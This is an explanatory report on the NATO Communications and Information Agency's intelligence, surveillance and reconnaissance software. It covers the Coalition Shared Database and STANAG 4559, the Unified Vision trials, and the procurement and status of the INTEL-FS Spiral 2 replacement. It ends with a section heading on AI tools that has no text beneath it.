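# NATO's intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance software services

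## What does NATO's technology agency provide to its intelligence staff?

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys, builds and runs the information technology that NATO's headquarters and military commands share. Much of that work is general, such as networks, laptops and cyber security. A smaller part serves the alliance's intelligence staff, the officers and civilians who answer commanders' questions. They find out what the allies already know, request new images or reports where that is not enough, and write up an answer. NCIA gives them software for this work, connects it to the member countries' systems and keeps it running. Most of the information that passes through the software comes from those countries.

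The allies created the agency on 1 July 2012 by merging five older bodies, as part of a wider reform of 14 agencies in seven countries (NATO, 2022). Older documents call it the "NCI Agency". Its headquarters are in Brussels, and it has other sites in The Hague, Mons and Oeiras. A supervisory board with one representative from each member country oversees its parent organisation, and fundamental decisions on policy, finance or organisation need every country's agreement. According to NCIA's *Annual Report 2025*, the agency's costs that year were €1,261.4 million, and it awarded contracts worth €1.27 billion, 37% more than the year before.

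### Who owns the sensors and who buys the software

Most of the aircraft, satellites, ships and troops that gather information for NATO belong to individual member countries, but the alliance has a few of its own. NATO's *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2025) mentions the NATO Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Force, which flies surveillance drones, and the AWACS fleet, whose aircraft carry long-range radar.

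Countries also decide what intelligence to pass on. NATO attributes their difficulties in sharing to security concerns, internal procedures and technical constraints. Its declared aim is to favour a "responsibility to share" over "need to know", though no ally has to share everything. Software can address the technical constraints and make the procedures easier to follow. For example, a system that records who may see a report saves an officer from working it out by hand. But nothing NCIA builds for intelligence staff can make one government trust another.

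Several NATO bodies share the work on any new system. Allied Command Operations, which plans and conducts the alliance's operations, states what its staff need. Allied Command Transformation, the command responsible for future capabilities, turns those needs into requirements and collects evidence for the committees that decide whether to fund the system. In 2023, for instance, its headquarters asked companies about the state of the art in core communications and multimedia services to support decisions on commonly funded development (HQ SACT, 2023). NCIA then acquires the system, integrates it with NATO's other systems and maintains it.

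The agency starts work well before there is anything to buy. NCIA's *RFI-186962-APSS_ICOS* (2026), a request for information, is a market survey asking what companies could offer Allied Command Operations for managing surveillance data that the command buys or accesses on an unclassified network. The document states that it is not a request for bids. Requests like this are good evidence that a need exists, but they give little indication of whether anyone has met it.

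The same request concerns Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS), a programme to collect, share and analyse satellite data. Countries and companies own the satellites, which together form a "virtual constellation" named Aquila. Allied Command Operations wants images from them, and NCIA is building a management service that will give the command a single interface for ordering and retrieving commercial data. In July 2025, NATO listed 17 allies participating in the programme.

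### From a question to an answer

NATO uses "intelligence" to mean the finished product that analysts make by combining the results of surveillance and reconnaissance with other information. Surveillance is the persistent monitoring of a target, as when a drone circles a harbour for two days. Reconnaissance means gathering information to answer one specific military question, as when a drone flies over the harbour once to check whether a certain ship has left. The video from either flight becomes intelligence only after an analyst has looked at it, compared it with other sources and explained what it means.

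The "joint" in joint intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (JISR) refers to coordination across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and across the departments of a headquarters. Malcolm Green, who then led the agency's JISR work, described JISR as a combined function of intelligence and operations in a briefing for industry from about 2014, *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Business Opportunities*. The combination matters because the people who need information usually don't control the aircraft that could collect it.

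Intelligence staffs describe their work as a cycle of direction, collection, processing and dissemination. Suppose a bakery manager wants to know why the flour arrives late on some mornings. Direction is settling on that question and deciding who will look into it. Collection is noting the arrival times, ringing the mill and asking the driver. Processing is comparing this information and working out that the late mornings are all market days, when the high street closes. Dissemination is telling the person who places the orders, before the next market day. That person may well ask whether another road is open, which starts the cycle again.

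NATO has a second, narrower cycle for sensors, which Green's briefing divides into tasking, collecting, processing, exploiting and disseminating. "Exploiting" means getting meaning out of the raw material, as when an imagery analyst identifies the vehicles in a photograph. A commander's question may require several rounds of this cycle, or none if the answer is already in the files. Much of the value of intelligence software lies in finding out whether the answer is there before anyone sends an aircraft.

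### Functional services and data stores

In NATO's terminology, a functional service is software that supports one kind of staff work, such as intelligence or logistics, and relies on more general technology. NATO's *C3 Taxonomy baseline* (2019), part of a standard classification of the alliance's consultation, command and control capabilities, distinguishes three kinds of service. Communications services carry data. Core services are tools that every user needs, such as file storage or email. Community-of-interest services, which include functional services, are for people who share a line of work.

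The software for intelligence staff at NATO commands is Intelligence Functional Services, or INTEL-FS. Green's briefing also names functional services for electronic warfare and for joint operations, including targeting. These services are of little use without the layers underneath, so intelligence staff depend partly on projects unrelated to intelligence. In one current project, NCIA is consolidating several NATO Secret networks into a single environment for 32 locations and plans final acceptance for the end of 2027.

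Intelligence staff also use a separate store for sensor data, the Coalition Shared Database. It holds images, video and reports in a standard form so that allied systems can search for them. INTEL-FS manages the staff's requests, records and finished products. In the harbour example, an analyst would search the database by place and time for Tuesday's drone video, and would use INTEL-FS to find out which headquarters asked about the harbour, who is preparing the reply and what the last assessment concluded.

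INTEL-FS and the Coalition Shared Database are separate systems with separate histories, but they have to work together. On its own, the database would give analysts footage without showing why it was requested, while INTEL-FS would give commanders conclusions without the images behind them. Green's plans for the next increment of INTEL-FS listed the database, under the name "Dataserver", among the systems with which the software had to interoperate, along with NATO's ground surveillance programme and other functional services.

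### The JISR Centre

NCIA's JISR Centre does this work. Its chief, Matt Roper, said in NCIA's *The NCI Agency enables accelerated NATO decision-making* (2024) that the centre's experts use software and system designs to make different surveillance capabilities work together, so that what NATO and national platforms collect is accessible from alliance networks in approved standards. According to NCIA's *Joint Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance*, the agency helps draft strategies and policies, and its role continues through acquisition, integration and testing. The services are primarily for NATO forces, but member countries and partners can use and adapt them.

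NCIA divides its JISR staff among four areas. It names the areas but describes their work only as a whole, so matching tasks to areas takes some inference.

*Intelligence applications* is the area closest to the daily work of intelligence staff, and INTEL-FS fits here.

*Operational support* appears to cover helping the forces that fly the sensors. The centre spent several years bringing NATO's Alliance Ground Surveillance drones into service, a capability that has since grown into the NATO Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Force. NCIA helps to run and accredit the force's infrastructure, connects it to NATO's wider infrastructure and has helped move the force's systems into a new headquarters building. The centre also works on keeping the AWACS aircraft in service and on the programme to replace them. For the replacement programme, it has assessed whether industry's proposals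 are compatible with NATO's JISR systems.

*Electronic warfare and sensors* covers detecting and countering signals and devices. The centre's technical work includes defence against drones and roadside bombs, as well as navigation warfare, the contest over satellite positioning signals.

*Geospatial services* provide maps, the systems that manage them, and weather and ocean data. The other areas rely on these services because every image and report needs a location before anyone can search for it by place. In *NISRF GIS Data Management Service* (2026), a request for information from 2 April, NCIA sought companies that could manage mapping data for the surveillance force.

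The available figures for the centre's size are old. An undated speaker profile from the conference organiser IQPC gives "around 80 staff" across Brussels, Mons and The Hague, but it was written when the unit was still called the JISR Service Line and one of its four areas had a different name. The usual budget figure, about €25 million a year, comes from Green's briefing, which forecast a turnover of €25.5 million for 2014. More money than that passed through the unit, as Green also listed €96.4 million of NATO investment funds under its management and €133 million in acquisition money from third parties.

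NCIA's report for 2025 gives totals for the agency but no separate figures for the JISR Centre. The agency has grown by about 1,000 people since 2015, and the surveillance force, APSS and the AWACS replacement have all added to the centre's work since Green's forecast. The centre is probably larger than it was in 2014, but public information about its current staff and budget is not enough to confirm this.

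### Who pays

New NCIA systems for the whole alliance usually rely on common funding, to which all member countries contribute under an agreed formula. NATO holds this money in a civil budget, a military budget and the NATO Security Investment Programme. In 2025 the civil and military budgets accounted for 47% of the value of the agency's contracts and the investment programme for 26%. Another 13% came from multinational funding, where a group of countries pays for something that not every member wants or needs, or where donors contribute to a purpose such as support for Ukraine. NCIA's own operating and governance costs made up most of the rest.

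Once a system is running, the bodies that use it pay for its upkeep. NCIA sets its charges to recover its costs, which it calls a no-profit, no-loss basis. In 2025 it missed break-even by €5.9 million. It had 156 customer agreements that year, worth €440.9 million in total. Fourteen were with NATO headquarters and the command structure, and the other 142 were with smaller entities. The commands draw on the common budgets, so much of this is the allies' shared money moving between NATO bodies. The arrangement does at least give each service a price, which a command can weigh against its other needs.

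The prices come from a service catalogue. According to NCIA's *Customer Area*, a service can carry a one-time charge for setting it up, as well as charges for operating and maintaining it and for eventually replacing or updating it. The supervisory board ratifies the customer rates and NATO's Budget Committee approves them. Some standard items, such as printing and managed laptops, now have a simplified online catalogue. Everything else still goes through a Customer Request Form, which has an annex for NATO software, according to NCIA's *Products and services*. The agency checks the request, decides whether to accept it and prepares a price proposal, and work starts only after the customer agrees.

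Member countries and NATO bodies can use NATO-owned software at no cost if they license it properly, while outsiders pay a distribution fee. NCIA delivers software products without installation, configuration or maintenance, which it offers as separate services, along with training. A country that adopted a NATO-owned intelligence tool would save the licence fee but still need money or its own staff to keep it running.

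Any price for an intelligence application therefore needs a date and a unit. NCIA issued version 9.1 of its 2025 rates for all customers except NATO headquarters, which has a separate arrangement, and has since published rates for 2026 and a catalogue for 2027. Some rates are charged per unit, while others cover the entire service regardless of the number of users. The main price column in the costed catalogue is for in-service support, so it is a guide to what a command pays to keep an application running. Contracts and tender papers are a better source for what NATO paid to develop the application.

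## How do NATO members share surveillance images and sensor data?

The Coalition Shared Database (CSD) is a network of servers that different countries and NATO bodies run at many sites. An ally that joins can keep its images on its own server and still let other allies find them through a shared catalogue.

### From one country's drone to another's analyst

Suppose a Norwegian drone took the harbour video in the earlier example, and an analyst in the Netherlands needs it. *Distributed Information Management through Coalition Shared Data*, by Essendorfer, Kuwertz and Sander, explains how the exchange works. The Norwegian unit stores the clip on its local server with metadata describing the area and time it covers, the type of product, the sensor it came from and the system that published it. The metadata also gives the clip's classification and its releasability, meaning which countries or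 organisations may see it.

The Norwegian server then passes the catalogue entry, without the video, to the other servers in the network. The Dutch analyst searches the local server by place and time, finds the entry and requests the video, which crosses the network only at that point. If the analyst marks up a frame or writes a report, the Dutch server stores the new product with a link to the original video and sends its catalogue entry back to Norway.

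This saves a lot of traffic, since a catalogue entry is tiny compared with a video and most users never need most of the files. It also makes the system depend on the metadata. If someone mistakenly enters the coordinates of the next port along the coast, the analyst's search will miss the clip. A less obvious problem is that each server may check incoming entries and discard those that break its own rules, so a clip can be visible in one part of the network and missing from another.

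Essendorfer and colleagues recommend checking products in the software where people create them, because whoever made a mistake can still correct it there. Later in the process, rejecting a faulty entry means losing the information, so they suggest publishing it with a quality marking that explains what is wrong. One set of checks for the whole coalition would prevent the gaps between servers, but every country would have to agree to the rules and implement them the same way.

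### What the standard covers

Servers from different manufacturers can do all this because they follow STANAG 4559, a NATO standardisation agreement. Edition 4, from 2018, has three technical parts:

- AEDP-17 covers finished products such as images, reports and video clips. It defines the metadata, how other software stores and retrieves files, and how servers exchange catalogue entries.
- AEDP-18 covers live streams, including video and radar data on moving vehicles.
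- AEDP-19 covers the requests, tasks and plans behind the collection, and links each task to the products that answer it. INTEL-FS manages similar records.

AEDP-17 is part of the standard and runs to 468 pages. Its stated aim is to provide a standard interface for searching the different libraries that NATO and its members maintain (NATO, 2018). The implementation guide for earlier editions was a separate document, AEDP-5 (NATO, 2008), which is no longer active.

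The standard leaves the most sensitive decisions to governments. It has fields for classification and releasability, but each country decides what to enter in them. It also does not cover the design of national networks, the systems that check a user's identity or the security rules for a particular operation. In its wider architecture for surveillance systems, NATO (2018) warned that security and data-sharing policies could still keep data from commanders, and that senior national officials had to settle those policies.

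*Interoperable Data Distribution Through Coalition Shared Data by Means of Standardization* (Rodenbeck, Haferkorn and Essendorfer, 2024) describes how a team of national experts maintains the standard. For a major change, good practice is for at least three countries to build prototypes and test them against each other. The team aims to have a tested specification within three years and a new edition within five. It also plans smaller, more frequent updates because users often need a solution sooner. According to NATO (2010), Edition 3 changed the metadata so much that systems using the first two editions were no longer compatible with it.

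### From Kosovo to the 2016 declaration

The shared database grew out of NATO's difficulties in the Kosovo conflict of 1999. Several allies had digital surveillance systems, but they had not agreed on a process for requesting and sharing the results, and the specifications for exchanging data were missing or too vague. A group of countries responded with a series of projects that ran until 2015. Their experts wrote specifications, companies and research institutes built prototypes, and military users tested them in exercises. The experts then revised the specifications and repeated the process.

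The last of these projects, MAJIIC 2 (Multi-intelligence All-source Joint ISR Interoperability Coalition), developed procedures for managing requests and collection, as well as the technical basis for the CSD servers. Edition 4 of STANAG 4559 incorporated its results. In *How NATO Makes the Unknown Known*, Murray (2016), then head of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance at NATO headquarters, called this work fundamental to much of what NATO's JISR initiative achieved. Murray gave similar credit to BICES (Battlefield Information Collection and Exploitation Systems), a multinational intelligence network that used CSD servers and worked with NCIA on ways to synchronise data across networks with different security rules.

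NATO leaders launched the initiative at their Chicago summit in 2012, after operations in Afghanistan and Libya. In Murray's view, the alliance arguably had enough sensors for those operations, but it had too few trained people, outdated procedures and poor connections. In Libya, NATO took months to get "cross-cueing" right, which means using one sensor's detection to direct another sensor to the same spot.

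On 10 February 2016, allied defence ministers declared that JISR had reached initial operating capability, meaning that a first version was ready for use. In a statement reproduced in *NATO reaches milestone on Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (Lambert, 2016), they promised better connections, more training and better procedures for handling information. Most of the effort had gone into the NATO Response Force for 2016, the troops on call that year for a crisis. The force gained a deployable network that countries could connect their own sensors to. The alliance as a whole gained new doctrine and access to more than 100 training courses, over three times as many as during the Afghanistan operation.

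NATO made the declaration before its own surveillance drones had arrived. The tests had centred on one force, so they did not show that every ally's forces could exchange data. Initial capability normally leads to a declaration of full capability, but NATO decided never to declare full capability for JISR and to keep improving it instead. That is sensible for technology that changes so quickly, but it leaves no end point against which to judge the programme.

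### What the trials found

NATO tests its members' ability to share surveillance data in a series of trials called Unified Vision. The first took place in Ørland, Norway, from 18 to 29 June 2012. *Unifying Our Vision* (Martin, 2014) reports 14 participating countries and about 1,250 people, while NATO (2012) reports 17 countries.

Martin, a US Air Force officer at NATO's air command in Izmir, describes one of the scenarios. A Norwegian aircraft detects signals from an anti-aircraft missile launcher about 60 miles away, in a suburb across a border. The commander will not approve a strike until someone has confirmed what the target is and estimated the danger to civilians, but clouds block the fighter jets' view. Special forces near the border launch a Raven, a small hand-thrown drone, which flies below the clouds and sends images to a NATO analysis centre. Analysts there identify the launcher,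 estimate the likely damage and work out coordinates precise enough for a GPS-guided weapon. A fighter then receives the coordinates.

Every step in this chain crosses a boundary between services or countries, and the launcher may drive away at any moment. A searchable archive would help the analysts compare the new images with older ones, but the strike depends on live data and on someone with the authority to redirect the Raven.

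The trial had much more success with data than with authority. It had 159 technical objectives, such as delivering data in the standard formats and keeping delays short, and participants met 97 of them (61%). Bad weather and other outside circumstances prevented them from meeting another 14. Excluding those, the success rate was 67%. Each day had four or five separate scenarios, and data from one could not be used in the next, so the trial couldn't test how well analysts would build up a picture over time.

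Martin blames much of the shortfall on a missing command structure. Analysts could conclude that a sensor should be pointed elsewhere, but at first they had no way to tell its operators. Participants set up a makeshift operations centre on the first day and refined it over the first week, using personal mobile phones to reach the ground units. Most of the planning had taken place in the last three or four months before the trial, largely among technical specialists. Martin mainly recommended that the next trial put command first.

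In that 2014 trial, NATO evaluated the first results of the JISR initiative and found further weaknesses in its architecture and processes. It worked on these before the exercises that led to the 2016 declaration. The 2016 trial tested a division of labour in which analysis centres in different countries share data and expertise. A US Global Hawk and a Belgian B-Hunter drone sent data to ten sites with 400 participants, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO Hosts ISR-Processing Exercise*. The scenarios included rescuing a hostage and protecting a convoy.

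Unified Vision 2018 began on 11 June and lasted two weeks. NATO (2018) reported about 1,250 participants from 17 NATO countries, plus Finland and Sweden, which were then partners. They worked from several sites in Europe and North America, over various networks. Aircraft, ships and ground sensors collected data, and participants tested whether one ally could process and analyse what another had collected.

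*Unified Vision 2018 analyses* (Bjørnstad, 2020), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, examines how people worked together during the 2018 exercise. Participants filled in questionnaires from a NATO research group before and after the exercise. Those who reported better information sharing also tended to report better decisions and a better shared understanding of the situation. Trust was good overall but lower after the exercise than before it. People trusted colleagues in their own analysis cell more than those in other cells, which suggests that an analyst may hesitate to rely on another cell's report even with access to it. Participants also saw room for improvement in the technology and procedures. The sample was small, and the researchers changed the questionnaire on site, so the drop in trust is more a reason for further study than a firm result.

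The 2020 trial was much smaller, with 250 participants from twelve countries (NATO, 2020). In 2023, 18 allies and Sweden used 25 sea, land, air and space systems to respond to a fictitious crisis made worse by natural disasters (NATO, 2023). Canada practised sending video to its allies in near real time during the exercise (Zalot, 2023, *Exercise UNIFIED VISION*). These accounts by organisers and participants are reliable on who took part, but they don't include a count of passed and failed objectives like Martin's.

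### NATO's own drones

Alliance Ground Surveillance gave NATO a source of images that no single country controls. The programme's RQ-4D Phoenix drones, a version of the Global Hawk, became operational in 2020 and fly from Sigonella in Sicily. Their radar can track moving objects over a wide area and produce images of places of interest. An analysis centre at the same base turns the data into intelligence.

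Under STANAG 4559, a radar image or written report from the drones is a finished product, covered by AEDP-17, and a feed of moving targets is a stream, covered by AEDP-18. Analysts elsewhere can therefore receive the drones' data through the same kinds of server as national data. NCIA, which connects the drones' infrastructure to NATO's wider systems, has not published a detailed account of how the data flows from Sigonella to each command.

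The drones now belong to the NATO Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Force (NISRF). During the naval activity Neptune Strike 25-4, the force helped two joint force commands find and track targets at the same time, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO ISR Force employs RQ-4D Phoenix to support NATO maritime vigilance*. In February, NISRF (2026) reported that it had joined the Steadfast exercises for the first time, supporting the Allied Reaction Force. In June, NISRF (2026) announced that it had then spent weeks operating across Norway and Finland. These operations are better evidence of routine use than a trial every few years, but they show only that NATO can distribute data from its own aircraft.

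Planned aircraft will supply more data. At the Ankara summit in July 2026, NATO announced plans to add the MQ-4C Triton, a maritime surveillance drone, to the force, and 11 allies announced they would jointly buy Saab GlobalEye radar aircraft to replace the AWACS fleet, Janes (2026) reported. The Triton plan is based on a letter of intent from four countries. European companies would supply parts of the ground station and data-processing infrastructure, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *NATO signals intent to expand maritime ISR with MQ-4C Triton*.

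### What still gets in the way

Releasability is the limit that engineers can do least about. Whitehead (2025), in *NATO's Codification Gap*, a report for the European army commanders' organisation Finabel, argues that allies classify too much. A particular problem is NOFORN, a US marking that forbids sharing with non-Americans. Whitehead proposes making intelligence releasable to all allies by default, with exceptions for highly sensitive material. This would be easy to build into software, but governments would first have to accept it. Even then, if a user passes on a file without the metadata that holds its release label, the recipient may not know who is allowed to see it.

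Separate networks delay sharing even when a product is cleared for release. Countries keep secret data on their own networks, and a file can move to another network only through a gateway that security authorities have approved. In Afghanistan, NATO set up a common network in 2010 that eventually let 48 countries share intelligence. It was tied to that mission, so in 2012 the alliance began Federated Mission Networking, a programme to make the approach permanent. For the CSD, the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB built a tool that synchronises servers through an approved gateway, which lets allies share a catalogue without merging their networks.

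Bandwidth matters most for live video, which needs a steady connection for as long as someone is watching. Sending catalogue entries first helps with stored files but does little for a live feed. On 18 November 2026, NATO released its first alliance-wide strategy for 5G, 6G and satellite communications (NATO, 2026). The strategy could ease the problem if countries invest in the networks, but it is too recent to have changed what a deployed unit can send.

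Countries also adopt the standards unevenly. An ally can ratify a NATO standard with reservations, and Martin noted that countries certify their own forces as compliant. Whitehead finds that NATO still has no single, enforced system for checking compliance. Commercial products have helped to spread the technology. Airbus' *Fortion® CSD* (2025) lists operational use of the company's server in eight countries and in a BICES surveillance cell, but this is the vendor's own count, and other allies may use different servers or none.

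The main practical remedy is to connect systems and find out what fails. *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (JFTC, 2026) reports that participants ran over 30,000 tests on more than 600 capabilities at that year's CWIX, a NATO interoperability event where the STANAG 4559 team can also test changes. The tests covered many kinds of military system, and the total does not show how often those involving surveillance data succeeded. Whitehead also proposes setting surveillance targets for each ally in NATO's defence planning, measuring how quickly countries deliver intelligence, and holding a Unified Vision exercise every year. In 2018, NATO described the Unified Vision trials as taking place every two years, but by 2025 it gave the interval as three years.

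## What does INTEL-FS do, and how is it being replaced?

NATO commands use INTEL-FS to keep track of what they want to know, who is finding it out and what they have learned. NCIA has ordered an almost completely new system, Spiral 2, to replace the first version, Spiral 1. Much of the public information about both comes from the tender for Spiral 2, in which NCIA set out its requirements and answered nearly 180 questions from potential bidders.

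### The first version

Spiral 1 dates from 2016. According to NCIA's *Invitation For Bid IFB-CO-14783-INTELFS2 Amendment 3* (2021), it keeps records of "battlespace objects", such as people and military units, and helps staff manage their questions and requests. It also supports targeting and holds a catalogue of surveillance products. Two other NATO systems use its data: TOPFAS, which staff use to plan operations, and NCOP, which shows commanders a shared picture of a situation.

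In NCIA's *NATO Agency plans to release Invitation for Bids to upgrade NATO intelligence* (2020), Trond Skaar, a scientist at the agency, said that the existing version of INTEL-FS already gave commands relevant and timely intelligence. Its main problem was its age. Its screens are based on a tool from about 2005 to 2007 that was modelled on Microsoft Outlook, and they depend on Silverlight, a browser plug-in that Microsoft has since retired. NCIA also wanted new functions for managing collection, using signals intelligence and supporting ballistic missile defence, and better connections to other NATO and national systems. NCIA declined to give bidders the test results from Spiral 1, so outsiders can't easily judge how reliable the old software was.

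NCIA told bidders to expect a complete rewrite, with little of the old code and very few automated tests to reuse. They also could not drop any existing function without the agency's agreement. This is demanding because the contractor has to reproduce years of accumulated features before users see much benefit from the new ones.

### Two contracts and one interface

NCIA split Spiral 2 into two contracts, one for the back end and one for the user applications. The back end stores and searches the records and exchanges data with other systems. Intelligence staff use the applications in a web browser. Companies could bid for either or both, but they had to submit separate bids and could not make one conditional on the other.

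The two halves communicate only through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. NCIA generates the first version of the API automatically from its information model, a formal description of every type of record and the links between them. The back-end contractor maintains the API, but NCIA has to approve every change. This arrangement should let the agency replace one half without rebuilding the other.

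One bidder wrote that an automatically generated API would be far from enough to support everything the user applications had to do. NCIA replied that it expected only minor refinements, since the API mainly lets applications query a stable set of records, and that the front-end contractor could report problems at the start of each stage of work. Another bidder asked who would be responsible for making the two parts work together. NCIA answered that if both parts complied with the API, they would already be "pre-integrated".

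That may be true of the data format, but two programs can follow the same interface and still make a slow or confusing system. In addition to using the API, NCIA required the back-end contractor to run tests with the new applications, and planned for its own testers and future users to try the software at every stage.

NCIA's *Invitation For Bid IFB-CO-14783-INTELFS2 Amendment 8* (2021) lists 14 user applications, which fall roughly into three groups:

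- Five direct the work. They manage intelligence requirements, requests for information, collection requirements, plans for collection and exploitation, and records of the organisations that operate sensors.
- Seven hold and analyse information. They cover battlespace objects, products, targets, the current situation, ballistic missile threats, search and analysis.
- Two support the rest: a dashboard and a tool for managing user accounts.

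NCIA calls the applications "loosely coupled", meaning that each should work without the others. They share one map component, mostly because each copy takes up a lot of memory.

The tender's name includes "BMD", for ballistic missile defence, because of the missile application. Staff use this application to record an opponent's missile forces, study where launchers could drive and hide, and rank the opponent's possible actions by likelihood and danger. INTEL-FS receives information about where a missile came from from another system, rather than calculating it, and groups launches that happen close together in time into salvos.

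### Moving people and records

NCIA expected several thousand users to connect from many organisations to a small number of NATO data centres, and required the back end to support 2,000 users at once. Each user belongs to an "organisational node". A new record is visible only within its author's node until someone publishes it. After that, users in other nodes can find it if they have the right access.

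Two smaller rules deal with common mistakes. Users can connect to only one dataset at a time, which should keep fictional enemies from exercises out of real assessments. The software must also give every exported file the highest classification and the narrowest release marking of anything in it, so a document is less likely to lose its release marking as people pass it around.

NCIA also planned what to do in case the new back end was late. The front-end contractor would first connect the new screens to the old Spiral 1 database through a temporary software layer. If the new back end was still not ready, the contractor would continue working with a mock version that returned sample answers. Once the real back end was available, all the applications would switch to it and NCIA would retire Spiral 1.

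The agency planned to move a few users at a time and to keep Spiral 1 running until its replacement was stable. People would therefore keep adding records to Spiral 1 after the first transfer, and the migration software has to transfer those too.

### Records and the links between them

The basic unit of INTEL-FS is the intelligence information entity, a record with a defined type. NCIA counted 172 types in the Spiral 2 model. Some describe things in the world, such as a person or a unit, and others describe the staff's own work, such as a request or a collection task. Each type has its own fields, and the software checks what a user enters against the model before saving it.

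About 3 million existing records have to move to the new system, and many are older than Spiral 1. The new model contains all of the old one, so each old record should fit, but the records may still contain errors. NCIA required the contractors to test with real operational data, including its "flaws", which suggests that the agency expected to find some.

The new system also has to handle far more data. NCIA required it to accept 2 million new records a day, enough to take in the whole existing collection in a day and a half. Several requirements also mentioned searching a trillion items. When a bidder asked whether this was a mistake, NCIA corrected the figure to 100 million in most of them. It kept the trillion for one search function because Spiral 2 may receive large numbers of small documents that other software produces automatically from sensor data.

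Much of the value of typed records comes from the links between them. A graph query treats each record as a point and each relationship as a line, and follows the lines. For example, an analyst could start from a warehouse, find everyone who has visited it, and then find where else those people have been. An ordinary database of tables can answer the same question, but it has to match up more tables at each step, which can become slow. NCIA asked for fast graph queries and suggested Neo4j, a graph database that Spiral 1 already used, but let bidders propose something else.

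Analysts can also count how many links a point has, which is called its "degree centrality". In a network of people, this gives a rough idea of who is well connected, though a person may have many links only because analysts have written a lot about them. NCIA found that the same measure can identify unanswered requests. Each answer counts as a link, so staff can filter out every request that has one and see which are still waiting.

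### Four workflows

A workflow is the series of steps that a record goes through. NCIA named four for Spiral 2:

- The request workflow handles questions that one organisation sends to another. These are either requests for information, which someone may be able to answer from existing knowledge, or requests for surveillance and reconnaissance.
- The task workflow handles instructions: collection tasks for the units that operate sensors, and exploitation tasks for analysts.
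- The collation workflow connects products to battlespace objects, so that a report about a ship is available from the ship's own record.
- The dissemination workflow applies to every type of record. An author saves a draft and submits it for approval. An approver either accepts it, after which someone can publish it, or rejects it with comments.

The request and task workflows must be compatible with the part of STANAG 4559 that covers requests and tasks, so that national systems can interpret requests from a NATO headquarters.

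### An invented example

This invented example uses functions that NCIA ordered. A commander wants to know whether a cargo ship in a harbour is loading missile parts. The intelligence staff enter this as a priority requirement and break it down into smaller questions, such as whether the ship is still at the pier and whether anyone has brought crates on board. They also enter 18:00 on Thursday as the latest time an answer would be useful.

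An analyst searches the records and finds only a photograph from three weeks ago. The analyst sends a request for information to two other headquarters, but neither has anything newer, so the staff create a collection requirement. A collection manager ranks it against the other demands on the available aircraft, then issues a collection task to a drone unit and an exploitation task to a team of imagery analysts.

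On Wednesday the drone films a crane lowering six long crates into the ship's hold. An imagery analyst writes a report and links it to the ship's record. A graph query starting from that record finds a vessel nobody had asked about, which has the same owner and is due in the same harbour on Sunday.

The analyst submits the report for approval. The approver rejects it, explaining in a comment that the release marking leaves out two countries whose ships are patrolling nearby. The analyst corrects the marking, the approver publishes the report, and at noon on Thursday the staff mark the request as fulfilled.

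The software would link the question, the task, the video and the report, so an officer reading the report a month later could find out why someone had ordered the flight, but it would not identify what was in the crates.

### Passing information to the Coalition Shared Database

The approved report is now available to other INTEL-FS users, but many allied analysts work on national systems. To reach them, it has to go through the NATO CSD, the alliance's own server in the shared network.

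STANAG 4559 defines two ways for other software to communicate with a CSD server. One uses CORBA, an older technology for connecting programs, and the other uses web services. When a bidder asked which one INTEL-FS should use to send information, NCIA answered that it should instead use a separate interface that the NATO CSD has just for INTEL-FS, in a simpler and more modern style. The contractor could choose any of the server's interfaces for data going from the CSD to INTEL-FS.

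NCIA did not give a reason in its answer. A custom interface may be easier to build and maintain, and allies' servers can still receive the information in the standard form because the NATO CSD follows the 2018 version of the standard. But INTEL-FS depends on one particular server to send information out, so an ally that wanted to use it with another company's CSD server might have to build the missing interface first.

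According to NCIA's *Book II* (2020), part of the original tender, the first version of the application for collection requirements instead connects directly to the standard's workflow services. A user can create a collection request, follow its status and link it to the products that fulfil it. This interim version omits the usual approval and publishing steps, which were to follow once the new back end was ready. Until then, staff would presumably have to arrange approval outside the software.

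### From tender to delivery

The project fell behind schedule before it started. In March 2020, NCIA planned to invite bids by the middle of that year and award a contract in early 2021. It estimated the combined value of the two contracts at €15.8 million, but expected to update this early figure.

The agency issued the tender on 22 December 2020 and later moved the bid deadline from 6 April 2021 to 29 April. It released *Responses to Clarification Requests #10* (NCIA, 2021) in May, which suggests bidding was still open.

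NCIA awarded both contracts to STM, a Turkish defence technology company, according to Defence Industry Europe's *STM to develop critical intelligence software for NATO*. The agency had taken care to let different companies build the two halves. Using a single contractor reduces the risk of disputes over who is responsible when something fails. The separate API could still be useful if NATO later wants another company to take over one half.

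STM dates the kick-off meeting to 12 September 2022, about a year and a half after the original target date for awarding the contract. The delay affected missile defence, because NCIA had wanted the first functions for recording an opponent's missile forces in use before the end of 2022. STM's plan schedules a delivery to NCIA about every four months, so even the first would have come in January 2023.

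STM plans nine increments over roughly three and a half years, followed by a one-year warranty. NCIA's tender had eleven increments for the user applications alone. The mock back end may explain part of the difference, because NCIA had said it would merge that stage into later work if the real back end was available in time.

The contract terms in the tender also allowed NCIA to accept an application as delivered when it still lacked some of the features originally requested. NCIA would sort each application's requirements into those it must have and those it should or could have, and accept the application once it met all the "must haves". The contractor would then receive 90% of the price of the accepted requirements, and the rest in four payments during the warranty. It could also earn a 5% bonus for reaching certain milestones on time.

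The work should have ended around March 2026 according to STM's schedule, and the software would now be under warranty. Public information does not confirm whether that happened. NCIA's report for 2025, published in July 2026, names several other systems, including new tools for missile defence, but does not mention INTEL-FS. The report is short and selective, so the omission is not evidence that the project failed. Intelligence staff at a NATO command today could be using Spiral 1, Spiral 2, or the new screens on top of the old database.

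### A wider programme

NATO also has a broader programme, Intelligence and ISR Functional Services, which, as its name suggests, covers software for surveillance and reconnaissance as well as intelligence. In 2022, NATO began work on Spiral 2, the new INTEL-FS, while up to ten alternatives for the broader programme were still due for costing.

The programme's status is also unclear, and NCIA did not mention it in the report for 2025. Its outcome could decide how long Spiral 2 stays in use. If NATO builds on INTEL-FS, new tools could use the same records through the API, but switching to a different product will mean moving those 3 million records again, along with everything staff have added since.

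## Do NATO's AI tools depend on these systems?

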